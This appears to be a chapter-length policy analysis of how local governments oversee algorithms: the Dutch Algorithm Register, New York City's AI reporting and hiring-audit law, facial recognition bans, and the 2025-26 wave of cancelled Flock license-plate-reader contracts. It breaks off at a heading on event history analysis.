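Registers and audit laws can fail in the same way as a contract that promises an audit the city never asks to see. A register does some good only if a local government joins it, fills it in, and then makes a different decision because of what its staff wrote or what somebody else read. Outsiders can easily check who has joined and can partly check what members have filled in, but they rarely see whether any decision changed.

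Most Dutch municipalities belong to a single national register, and New York City has been trying since 2018 to find out which algorithms its agencies use.

### Joining the Dutch register and filling it in

The Dutch government launched its national Algorithm Register in December 2022 with 14 organizations and 109 algorithms, according to user research by the Algoritmeregister team. Amsterdam's register was one of the models for the national register. Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026) reports that the city merged its register into the national one in January 2025, which saved it management costs.

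By June 5, 2026, the national register had 513 member organizations and 1,450 descriptions of algorithms, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The dashboard also gives the status of each of the country's 342 municipalities. The table compares the ten largest with the rest.

| | Ten largest | Other 332 | All 342 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined and published | 10 (100%) | 185 (56%) | 195 (57%) |
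| Joined, published nothing | 0 | 89 (27%) | 89 (26%) |
| Not joined | 0 | 58 (17%) | 58 (17%) |
| Descriptions | 240 | 659 | 899 |
| Descriptions per municipality | 24 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The register had 83% of municipalities as members, but only 57% of municipalities had published anything in it. The 57% is slightly too high, because the dashboard marks Drimmelen as having published but lists no descriptions for it.

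Size explains much, but not all, of the difference in how many descriptions municipalities publish. Amsterdam has 69, while Breda, also among the ten largest, has two. Asten, a small municipality in the south, has 13. Schiermonnikoog, an island with fewer than 1,000 residents, has published one, while Zwolle, Maastricht and Dordrecht, each with more than 100,000, have joined the register but published none.

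Between July 2025 and June 2026, the register's membership rose by 9% and its number of descriptions by 40%, so many of the new descriptions probably came from organizations that had already joined. Those descriptions do little for residents of the 58 municipalities that still have not joined.

### What the entries describe

In June 2026 the register listed 41 high-risk AI systems, 653 "impactful" algorithms and 757 others, so just over half the entries were in the least sensitive of its three categories.

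The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reviewed register entries that organizations added or updated between June and December 2025 (*Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). Nearly 20% were for secure email or for removing personal details from documents. Only 15% concerned social services and care, which are core municipal work and can greatly affect people's lives. The authority does not object to listing office software, but it worries that such entries distract from the register's main purpose.

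Some entries describe sensitive systems. Utrecht has registered an algorithm that analyzes the backgrounds of young people suspected of drug crime or at risk of being drawn into it. The national child protection board has registered one that predicts whether young sex offenders will reoffend. These entries partly answer the objection Cath and Jansen raised against the first city registers, which listed nothing on policing or welfare.

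Other sensitive systems may still be missing from the register. *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (NL Times, 2021) reported that Deventer and Goirle were creating risk profiles of people on social assistance, that Maastricht and Nederweert were using algorithms to detect organized crime, and that Dronten was experimenting with algorithms. None of the five had any entries in June 2026. They may have stopped using these systems before the register opened, but the lack of entries doesn't show whether they did.

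The interior ministry wants 1,600 descriptions in the register by the end of 2026. From December 2025 to May 2026 the register gained about 27 a month, and at that pace it would reach the target in November. But the target doesn't specify which algorithms to add, so a municipality's redaction software counts as much toward it as a model for detecting welfare fraud.

An entry can also leave out the most useful information. The form has a field for assessments of the algorithm's impact, such as its effects on privacy or human rights. The data protection authority has itself registered an algorithm that sorts reports of data breaches by severity, and the "Impact assessment" field on the Algorithm Register's *Dutch Data Protection Authority* page reads "Field not filled in". The authority may have had a good reason, since the algorithm contains no personal data. But a blank field could mean that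 an assessment was unnecessary, that nobody did one, or that somebody did one and forgot to record it.

### Why nobody can calculate how complete it is

Nobody knows what share of the algorithms in use the register lists, because nobody knows how many are in use. That total is unknown for three reasons.

Dutch law has no single definition of an automated administrative decision, as Verboeket and van den Brink explain, and official documents define algorithms differently. Justice ministry guidelines describe an algorithm as a formula or model that a computer runs to solve a problem, answer a question or inform a decision. A spreadsheet that ranks permit applications would qualify, so by this definition practically every municipality uses algorithms. But in a 2018 survey, only 50% of the municipalities that responded said they used any.

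Second, municipalities often don't have a good list of their own algorithms. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom asked the ten largest for documents about their algorithms, and its *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* (2025) concluded that their inventories were in poor shape. Third, much of the software comes from suppliers, who may know more about its algorithms than the municipality does. VNG (2025), the association of Dutch municipalities, wants to help its members by approaching suppliers centrally.

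Researchers could still estimate completeness by sampling. Suppose an auditor finds *n* algorithms without using the register and then discovers that *m* of them are in it. If the register lists *R* algorithms in total, then

$$\text{completeness}\approx\frac{m}{n},\qquad \text{total in use}\approx\frac{R\,n}{m}$$

If, for example, a city lists 60 algorithms and the auditor finds 50, of which 20 are on the city's list, the list is about 40% complete and the city uses about 150 algorithms. This estimate assumes that the auditor is no more likely to find a registered algorithm than an unregistered one. In practice, the city and the auditor are both likely to miss an algorithm that staff have forgotten, so the method tends to make a register look more complete than it is.

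A 2024 audit of the national government came close to this test. The Netherlands Court of Audit collected a list of 433 government AI systems, and only 5% of them, about 22, were in the register, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The list included experiments and abandoned tests, so not every system could be expected to be registered, but 120 were in regular use.

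The data protection authority offers a more recent comparison. Ministries identified 370 algorithms when they prepared for the EU's AI Act. The register listed 199 algorithms from ministries and their agencies in July 2025, and 232 by late November. Dividing 232 by 370 gives 63%, but this probably overstates how complete the register is. The individual algorithms weren't matched in this calculation, so some of the 232 may not be among the 370.

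The Court of Audit's list and the ministries' own inventory cover central government, so neither shows how complete the municipalities' entries are. An auditor could draw up a similar list for a random sample of 20 or 30 municipalities. This would reveal more about the register than another year of counting the descriptions in it.

### The case for a legal duty

Registration is voluntary for municipalities, and the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wants parliament to change this. It points out that the government has been promising a compulsory register since 2022, and argues that a duty to register could considerably improve the number and quality of entries for impactful algorithms. In an earlier report, it favored a risk-based duty, with a deadline for registering high-risk algorithms first. Municipalities could then register software such as email later.

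The Dutch interior ministry considered making algorithm registration a legal duty and rejected the idea for now. Its internal memo, *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025), warns that a legal duty would slow things down, take a lot of time and money, and require an expensive system of supervision. The memo doesn't explain the delay, but presumably some organizations would wait for the law to define what they must register.

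Andries Kok, a director at the municipalities' association, conceded to Gemeente.nu that many municipalities do nothing, but he still opposed making registration mandatory. The association has said that municipalities need more staff, expertise and money to meet their obligations under the AI Act. A law requiring registration would not by itself give a village the staff to write its first entry.

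In Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the state secretary told parliament that the government would develop standards that auditors can check, instead of a duty to register algorithms. An independent auditor would judge whether a municipality met the standards, and the municipality's leaders would answer to the elected council for the result. One advantage over a duty to register alone is that an auditor can look for algorithms that nobody listed. But the plan relies on councils to hold those leaders to account. A paper by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), based largely on research in municipalities, found that several safeguards for democratic control of algorithms were missing. It described knowing which algorithms are in use as a basic condition for that control.

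The state secretary also asked the government's audit service to test the quality and completeness of the register. In April 2026, Digital Government described the study as covering how organizations experience the publishing process and how consistently they fill in the form. Consistency is much easier to check than completeness, but a register with consistently completed forms can still omit the most important algorithms.

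The ministry's objections are less convincing because voluntary registration is not about to reach every municipality. It has worked well for large cities, and all ten of the largest take part, but 147 municipalities have either joined without publishing anything or not joined at all. For them, a duty limited to high-risk and impactful algorithms seems reasonable, provided that someone helps the smaller ones comply. The EU's registration rules will cover some high-risk systems, but not the "impactful" algorithms that fall outside the AI Act's definition.

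### Who uses the entries

The ministry says that the register is mainly for citizens but increasingly serves governments, regulators and researchers. Evidence of this wider use is easy to find. The data protection authority used the entries to show that office software was crowding out welfare algorithms. Campaigners also use the register. Bagchi (2025), in *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, the full report of the Bits of Freedom study, drew on it along with other public documents and freedom of information requests.

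That study also shows that a register entry can reveal little about how a municipality uses an algorithm or whether it can justify doing so. All ten municipalities had entries in the register by June 2026, but nearly all had missed the four-week legal deadline for providing the underlying documents. Bits of Freedom concluded from the documents four cities eventually supplied that municipalities can't always justify using an algorithm. It also found that they often use their most invasive systems on vulnerable people, such as those on social assistance, mostly for enforcement.

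A resident usually wants to know about one decision. Open State Foundation (2024), which campaigns for open government, tells the story of a Mr. de Blauw, whose municipality has overvalued his home. He goes in circles on the website, an official says that nothing can be done, and he makes progress only after he involves the ombudsman. The valuation stays too high because the computer calculated it that way. A register entry could show Mr. de Blauw that his municipality uses a valuation model and what data the model considers. That might help him write a better objection, but he still wouldn't know why the model got his house wrong.

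None of these sources describes a municipality that changed or dropped an algorithm because of its register entry. The dashboard counts members and descriptions, but not readers, complaints or withdrawn systems.

However, the register could have effects that nobody sees. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's work on digital rights, told Digital Government that being open about an algorithm pushes an organization to stay critical of it. An official who has to describe an algorithm's safeguards to the public may discover that it has none. If the city then abandons the algorithm before publishing an entry, the register has worked but has no record of it. This effect would be hard to measure in Amsterdam, because the city has also had separate checks for privacy, bias and legality since 2020, and those could be why an algorithm was abandoned.

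Researchers could use existing data to look for visible effects of the register. Each entry gives the algorithm's status and the date of its last change. Researchers could list every algorithm whose status changed from "in use" to something else, then search council minutes and local news for the reason. If councillors or journalists had often asked about the entry shortly before the change, that would be decent evidence that the register changes decisions.

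### New York City's incomplete lists

In 2018 the New York City Council passed a law creating a task force to recommend how agencies should handle automated decisions. The task force reported in late 2019, but the city never gave its members a full list of the systems in use, so they had to make recommendations without being able to see most of the tools. Mayor Bill de Blasio then appointed an officer to oversee algorithms, and Local Law 35 of 2022 required agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year.

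New York therefore has the kind of legal duty that the Dutch authority wants, but its list is still incomplete. In a 2023 audit of four agencies, including the police and the education department, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. A follow-up found that the city had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations by April 2026, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city had defined AI, formed a steering committee and begun to assess risks, but it still had no complete inventory, no consistent citywide standards and no formal way for the public to raise concerns.

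DiNapoli repeatedly criticized the system because agencies report on themselves and some of the risk assessments are voluntary. The city replied that its March 2026 report had documented a record number of tools. Both statements can be true, because a record may mean that agencies are reporting more fully, or that they are using more AI and reporting the same fraction of it.

The Dutch ministry wants to avoid the cost of supervision, and it could cite New York as evidence that a duty to register achieves little without it. New York's council seems to have decided to pay for supervision instead. Laws it passed in 2025 require a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyze agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for complaints. The office was due by June 2026. That August, City Hall said the budget included six positions for the office, but by September it had announced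 nothing more about the office's work.

### A hiring law that employers can decide doesn't apply

Local Law 144, New York's law on automated hiring tools, requires more of employers than a register does of agencies. Employers must have the tools audited every year for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of any algorithmic system. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

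In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's perspective. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for published audits and for notices to applicants. They found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The rest had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only to tools that play a large enough part in a hiring decision and gives employers a lot of discretion in judging whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". A Dutch municipality's blank page in the register is ambiguous in the same way.

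Employers' discretion may also make the published audits look better than hiring tools in general. The audits report an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8.

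That could mean that the tools are mostly fair, or that employers publish selectively. Suppose that 100 employers audit their tools and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If 35 of those 40 then decide that the law doesn't cover them and don't publish, 65 audits become public. Of those, 60 (92%) show a ratio of at least 0.8, compared with 60% of all the tools audited.

A regulator could remove much of this ambiguity by checking which employers use such tools, but New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did little of this. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The guide *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* gives the main figures:

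- The department reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.
- The department received two complaints about hiring tools in two years.
- The comptroller's staff made 12 test calls about the law to the city's 311 line, and operators sent only three to the right place.

The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that applicants were satisfied. If real callers fared as badly as the auditors, two complaints could represent eight attempts. Most people with a grievance would never have called. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often don't know an AI tool has screened them, and the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing. The law relies on complaints from applicants, but noncompliant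 employers don't tell them about the tool.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better training, written procedures and more reviews on its own initiative. If it follows through, the number of published audits and the share with ratios below 0.8 should both rise.

### Why other cities have not copied it

Other cities don't seem to have passed laws like New York's Local Law 144, even though New York is the country's largest city and the law is famous. The city documents that Liu reviewed generally focus on governments' own use of AI, and Local Law 144 was the only exception named. A smaller city outside the review may have passed something similar.

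Disappointing results can't explain why nobody copied the law in its first two or three years. The council passed it in 2021, but the first large study of compliance came out in 2024, and the comptroller's audit followed at the end of 2025. Those results may well explain why a city would hesitate now, which would be learning from another city's experience.

Competition between cities fits the general pattern, since this law regulates private employers, which AI use policies don't. New York can also be strict because few large employers would give up hiring there to avoid an audit. A smaller city might worry more about losing employers. Still, an employer that dislikes the law can stay and either stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover it, so the city loses no jobs.

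State laws are another possible explanation. Illinois and other states have passed rules on AI in hiring, and a city council may see little point in adding its own. In Shipan and Volden's study, state smoking laws made cities less likely to pass their own. This explanation fits the last few years better than 2021 and 2022, when few states had acted.

The simplest reason for not copying New York's law is probably that it is hard to run. A city needs legal authority over private employers and an agency that can tell a sound bias audit from a poor one. New York's consumer and worker protection agency missed most of the problems the comptroller found, and many cities have no such agency. If this is the main obstacle, the law's fame and the fear of losing employers make little difference to whether cities copy it.

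Council records could help settle the matter, especially records from a city that drafted a similar law and then dropped it. Better evidence about the law's effects may come from New York. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. The council had voted to regulate these tools five years earlier.

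## How scandal and public protest spread restrictions

Few places have copied New York's hiring law, but restrictions on police technology have twice spread quickly among American local governments. From 2019 to early 2021, about 16 cities banned their own agencies from using facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces. In 2025 and 2026, nearly 300 cities, towns and counties gave up automated license-plate readers. Almost all of those cameras came from one company, Flock Safety.

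### San Francisco's ban and the slowdown after 2021

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 in May 2019 to stop the police and other city agencies from using facial recognition. Somerville, Massachusetts, followed in June and Oakland in July. Boston's council voted unanimously for a ban in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. On the same day, The New York Times reported that Detroit police had arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, because of a false match. That September, Portland, Oregon, also barred private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public.

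Campaigners could cite the same alarming test results to any council, even where there had been no local scandal. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photo was wrong for up to 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The same year, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots.

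They also had a text to copy, a model surveillance ordinance that the ACLU and its allies had started promoting in 2016. It requires police who want drones, for example, to first publish a report on the drones' likely effects and a policy for using them. The council then holds a public hearing and votes, and the police report every year on how they used the drones. More than a dozen local governments had passed similar ordinances by 2020. San Francisco put its facial recognition ban and its approval procedure in the same law, then had to amend it within months because it had accidentally outlawed city-issued iPhones that unlock by recognizing a face.

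A surveillance ordinance requires debate on each new technology, whereas a ban covers only one. Councils can still approve the technology, as San Francisco did with about 400 Flock plate readers that its police began installing in 2024. But the debate can reveal problems that a routine purchase would not. In March 2026, Berkeley's police oversight board reviewed proposed surveillance purchases and warned that a plate-reader alert could automatically send a drone after a car, all on one company's system. As far as the board knew, nobody had assessed that combination (Berkeley PAB, 2026).

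The bans slowed after Minneapolis passed one in February 2021, and they have not returned to anything near their 2020 pace. King County, which includes Seattle, passed a ban that June, and voters in Bellingham, Washington, approved one in November. Later totals are a little over twenty, depending on whether they include counties and partial bans.

Some governments later loosened their restrictions. Murders had risen sharply across the country when New Orleans let its police use facial recognition to investigate violent crimes in July 2022, 19 months after banning it. Virginia barred most local police from using the technology in 2021 and allowed it again, with conditions, in 2022. San Francisco kept its ban, but in March 2024 its voters let the police try other new surveillance tools for up to a year before seeking approval.

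Most of the original bans appear to still be in force, although police have found ways around some of them. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighboring departments to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had been receiving live facial-recognition alerts from a private camera network, well beyond what the 2022 rules allowed. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), said that by August 2026 cities were adding real-time facial recognition to their camera networks.

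### How many governments have left Flock

Flock's cameras photograph each passing vehicle and record its plate, its appearance, the place and the time. Police can search those records, and many departments share theirs with other agencies around the country.

The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing Norfolk, Virginia, and San José over plate readers, keeps a database of local governments that have canceled or declined to renew contracts since the start of 2025. It listed 284 by October 22, 2026. Counting its entries by month gives this series:

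| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 2026 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 22 | 86 | 89 | 30 (to Oct 22) | | |

Two places appear twice, so the true total is 282. The pace fell from about three a day in August and September to 1.4 a day in October, although late entries may narrow that difference.

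Other trackers show the same jump. By the end of August, Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, had counted 214 departures since 2021, including 165 in 2026. There were 90 in August alone, four times as many as in July. Its 2026 total is higher than the Institute's 144 for the same months, probably because Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions, while the Institute excludes governments that only paused their cameras or switched to another company. A third project, Ban Flock Cameras, counted 82 terminations between August 2021 and May 2026, according to Common Dreams.

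Figures for the weeks since October are less reliable. Lamplight's *FlockWatch*, an automated tracker, reported on December 5 that 47 places had ended or paused their Flock cameras in the previous 30 days. But it counted Port St. Lucie, Florida, as the 47th based on a headline about cameras due for removal on September 30, so it seems to be including old news. If cancellations continued at October's pace, the Institute's total would have reached about 340 by December 5.

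Flock told TechSpot that more than 5,000 communities use its products, so the 282 are less than 6% of its customers. But about 1.7% of customers left in August alone, slightly more than the share of eligible cities that adopted a given smoking rule in an average year.

Flock also says that new city partnerships outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026. If "nonrenewals" meant all 165 departures that Secure Justice had counted, Flock would have signed about 1,650 new cities in eight months, or roughly a third of the communities it serves. The company may be counting only contracts that expired. That would leave out most of the departures, since 21 of the Institute's 30 entries for October are early terminations. Flock has not published the number of new customers, so outsiders can't check the ratio.

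### What set off the cancellations

The first scandal involved immigration enforcement. *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025) describes May 2025 reports revealing that local officers were running nationwide searches on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). An ICE agent without a Flock account could get data through a cooperative officer anywhere in the network. A city could therefore still be supplying data to ICE even if it forbade its own police to help the agency.

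Flock made matters worse by denying that it had federal contracts and then, in August 2025, admitting to a pilot program with two federal agencies, according to the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025). Many city officials learned only afterward how widely they had been sharing their data, and that agencies such as the Border Patrol had searched it, Michigan Public (2026) reported. According to Giaritelli's *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (2026), more than 2,300 police departments assist ICE in some way, although that doesn't always involve Flock.

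Immigration doesn't explain the cancellations in the summer of 2026 very well, at least judging by the short reasons the Institute gives for each. Only one of its 227 entries since July mentions federal or immigration access, compared with five of the 36 from the first half of the year. Most of the entries since July mention privacy, complaints from residents or a loss of trust.

By then the public had heard many reports of officers misusing license plate cameras. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026) catalogs more than 100 incidents, including cases of officers stalking romantic partners and police wrongly stopping drivers. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer faced 100 felony charges over misuse of Flock data, according to the governor's office. Some of these cases led directly to cancellations. Chesterton, Indiana, stopped using the cameras after appointing a special prosecutor to investigate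 a former police corporal, and Chandler, Arizona, stopped after an audit found misuse.

A Los Angeles inspector general alleged that in two months the city's police had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had mistakenly flagged as stolen (Smalley, 2026, *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*). The audit was damaging, but the figure isn't an error rate, which would also require the number of correct alerts. In July the police department announced that it would not renew its contract, saying that the terms let Flock own the data, but it was still negotiating in September. The Institute's July entries don't include Los Angeles, although *Tools of surveillance* in The Week counted the city's police among the 21 groups that stopped, or began to stop, using Flock that month.

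At the end of August two states with Republican governors restricted the cameras. Texas's Greg Abbott blocked state agencies from paying for them on August 28, just before the Texas Tribune reported that an agency had secretly spent $30 million from a tax on car insurance on a Flock network. Three days later Florida's transportation department banned plate readers from state highways. Governor Ron DeSantis had said that where Floridians drive was "none of the government's damn business". Neither state ordered local governments to cancel their contracts, but Texas took away state money for the cameras and Florida took away places to put them.

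These orders came too late to cause August's surge, but they probably prolonged it. In the Institute's list, Texas and Florida together had 13 cancellations in August and 23 in September, while cancellations in the rest of the country fell from 73 to 66. The list attributes nine of September's cancellations to state action. They include those in four Florida Panhandle counties that lost their permits for cameras on state roads, and in Plano, Texas, which disabled its cameras after Abbott's order.

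### From a records request to a council vote

In Pflugerville, a Texas city near Austin, campaigners got the council to act. Sam Aly, a resident, filed a public records request and found that hundreds of outside agencies had been searching the city's camera data. The city manager had staff cover the lenses and shut the system down before the council voted unanimously to end the contract. *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026) puts the number of outside searches at 1.6 million.

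Flock logs every search, so residents of other cities could request the same records and often make the same discovery. Bridgewater, a small town in Virginia, canceled its Flock service after the media revealed that police across the country had searched its data millions of times. Flock promotes the logs as a safeguard, and they worked as one in these cases.

National groups made such campaigns easier to repeat. The ACLU's *How to Fight Deployment of Flock* (2026) offered residents a range of tactics in July, just before the surge. DeFlock The USA's *120,000 Plate Readers* (2026) comes from an activist site that also has a camera map, a calendar of public meetings, a document collection, local chapters and a list of cancellations. Residents can use that list to show a nervous council that it would not be the first to cancel. Because the trackers serve the campaign as well as record it, their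 owners have an incentive to find as many cancellations as they can.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, counted at least 23 jurisdictions that ended or rejected Flock programs in 2025. It credited officials who had begun to treat surveillance purchases as political decisions, which it considered the year's most effective strategy against surveillance. Johnson and colleagues found that cities often buy AI with very little debate, so just putting a contract on a council's agenda could change the outcome.

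The motion was also much simpler than an ordinance. Midland, Texas, gave Flock 60 days' notice and Manvel gave 30, and neither had to define a technology or write exemptions for it. In many places the council didn't have to act. A police chief or sheriff made or announced at least eight of the 30 decisions in October.

Some officials said that other places had influenced them. Springfield, Oregon, dropped Flock in December 2025 after revelations in neighboring Eugene. The police chief of Menasha, Wisconsin, told the council that Flock's conduct toward other municipalities had "greatly diminished my trust in the company". The sheriffs of two Wisconsin counties and the police of several nearby towns left Flock in September, most of them in a joint statement. Many other places may just have been reacting to the same national news.

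The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, gave an unusual reason in October, saying that Flock's cameras had become "less useful" because other local governments had stopped using them. A city that leaves Flock's network takes its data with it, so the remaining members have less to search. Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, expects such departures to weaken the network. That would happen nationally only if departures outnumbered new customers, and by Flock's account they are far from doing so.

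People also applied pressure outside city councils by sawing down and smashing Flock surveillance cameras. St. Louis County, Minnesota, decided not to renew its contract after thieves took half of its cameras. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told critics to take their concerns to their city councils instead, as reported in OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026), though many had already done so.

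### Cancellation, replacement or a lasting rule

Cities mostly followed each other in leaving one company. Canceling a contract ends a particular use of AI but gives a city no rule for its next purchase.

Canceling a contract may not end the use of the cameras immediately. Hughes (2026) reports in *Flock Won't Take No For An Answer* that some cameras stayed in service after communities had canceled, and that police resorted to unplugging or removing the equipment themselves. Canceling also doesn't affect cameras that belong to somebody else. Asheville, North Carolina, ended its contract, but other municipalities still have cameras within the city limits.

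Some cities that dropped Flock's license plate readers then hired Axon, a rival that also sells Tasers, to do the same job, according to the security blog breached.company. The switch does little for residents worried about a searchable record of their movements unless the new contract has better terms. Tempe, Arizona, considered both replacing Flock and going without. The city withdrew an agenda item related to Axon's readers after a mix-up, according to DeFlock The USA's *Tempe Pulls Axon License Plate Reader Item* (2026). In late August it shut off all 33 of its Flock cameras and announced that it would not replace them, according to Centers's *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (2026). Englewood, Colorado, rejected Axon at the same meeting where it canceled Flock.

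Only three of the 284 entries record a rule that would outlast the contract. Sedona, Arizona, and Bolivar, Missouri, banned plate readers, and El Paso prohibited officials from deploying the cameras again without the council's approval. El Lago, Texas, had begun drafting a ban. The entries are only a sentence or two long, so they surely omit some rules, but lasting restrictions clearly spread much less than cancellations did. In Los Angeles, the civilian board that oversees the police voted to require public input and its own approval for any new plate-reader contract. That rule will still apply if the department and Flock reach an agreement.

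A city that keeps its cameras can limit how long it stores the data. New Hampshire's state law requires police to delete a reading within three minutes unless it matches a vehicle they are looking for. Suppose a city's cameras log 100,000 vehicles a day. With a 30-day limit, the database holds three million readings at any time. With a three-minute limit it holds

$$100{,}000\times\frac{3}{1{,}440}\approx 208$$

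because there are 1,440 minutes in a day. Police can still catch a stolen car as it passes, but they can't look up where somebody drove last week. This seems a better answer to most of the scandals than changing vendors, since an officer can't use old records to stalk someone if there are none. It would not have prevented the false alerts in Los Angeles.

Data sharing is harder for a single city to control. The council of Hutto, Texas, canceled its camera contract partly because partner agencies that searched the city's data were not bound by its police department's policies. A city can stop sharing, but it may then lose access to other agencies' cameras, which are a large part of what it pays for.

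### The case for keeping the cameras

Police call the cameras an invaluable crime-fighting tool, according to PBS News' *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target* (2026). Supporters say they help officers find suspects quickly. An officer with only a partial plate and a description of a truck would otherwise have few ways to search for it. Flock's CEO, Garrett Langley, finds it odd that communities would trust the police with guns and Tasers but refuse them a camera that reads plates on a public road. He also says that the cameras don't recognize faces and that customers own the images.

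In League City, a Houston suburb with 55 Flock cameras, 21,673 people voted to keep them in November 2026 and 25,436 voted against, according to unofficial results in *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras* (Percival 2026). The vote was advisory, but the council had already resolved to remove or cover the cameras within 72 hours of certifying a result against them. The 54% majority was clear, but much narrower than the many unanimous council votes would suggest. People who attend council meetings are probably angrier than the average voter.

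Neither side has good numbers on how much the cameras help. *Flock cameras in the Finger Lakes* (2026) lists investigative results among the questions still open in New York State after Auburn and Ithaca voted to leave. Salida, Colorado, canceled because its cameras had produced too few results, but poor results in a few towns are weak evidence about the other 5,000.

Flock has also added safeguards. It turned off its national search tool for California agencies, stopped them from setting up direct sharing with agencies outside the state, and blocked searches that mention immigration. Fortune (2026) reported that Santa Cruz still voted to leave Flock. Flagstaff, Arizona, tightened its data-sharing rules and shortened its retention period, but canceled in December 2025 anyway. In Barnstable, Massachusetts, the town council found that new safeguards "fell short".

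The search filter is weak because it relies on officers to type their real reason. *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Chad Marlow of the ACLU has seen searches with "hehehe" or "LOL" as the stated reason. Flock also offers departments a tool that looks for suspicious searches, and cites the arrests of officers as proof that it works. But as the ACLU points out, nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so Flock's tools could be catching 95% of them or 5%. An independent test would help settle this, and would benefit Flock if its tools are as good as it says.

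By the time these safeguards arrived, the argument in many towns had moved from features to whether the company could be trusted. The police chief of Martinsville, Virginia, gave up on the contract because "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system". A vendor can fix a search tool in a week, but it will find it harder to persuade a council that the fix works if what it said about its federal contracts has already proved wrong.

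### Why the second wave was faster and may not last

The first wave produced about 16 facial recognition bans in 21 months, fewer than one a month. The second produced 175 cancellations of Flock contracts in August and September 2026. Part of the difference is that a ban requires a new law, while thousands of governments already had a Flock contract they could end. The second wave also had much wider political appeal. The cities that banned facial recognition were mostly liberal, but in August 2026 two Arizona cities, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, ended their Flock contracts on the same day (Gioino, 2026, *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*).

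The Flock cancellations arguably also took more away from police than the facial recognition bans did. Many of the cities that banned facial recognition weren't using it, while cities that left Flock switched off equipment their officers used every day. If crime rises, those officers will have a stronger case for getting it back. New Orleans reversed its facial recognition ban after only 19 months, though its police had used the technology far less.

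Reversing a cancellation is also easier than repealing a ban. A council has to vote in public to repeal an ordinance, but a sheriff who canceled a plate reader contract without a vote may be able to sign a new one without a vote. Councils can change direction quickly too, as Oshkosh, Wisconsin, did when it approved a Flock contract in April 2026 and unanimously rescinded it the next day.

Police in Round Rock, Texas, started a pilot of Flock's license plate readers before the city council had voted on a contract. They have since stopped using the cameras, according to a local news report from December 4, 2026, that Lamplight listed the next day. Unless the city requires a council vote before a trial begins, another vendor could bring plate readers back the same way.

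## Can the evidence tell the four mechanisms apart?

A dated list of the governments that left Flock can't show how many would have left without the others' example. Political scientists' standard method for this problem can sometimes show that governments influence each other, but it is much worse at showing why. Nobody appears to have applied it to cities' AI safeguards.

### Event history analysis

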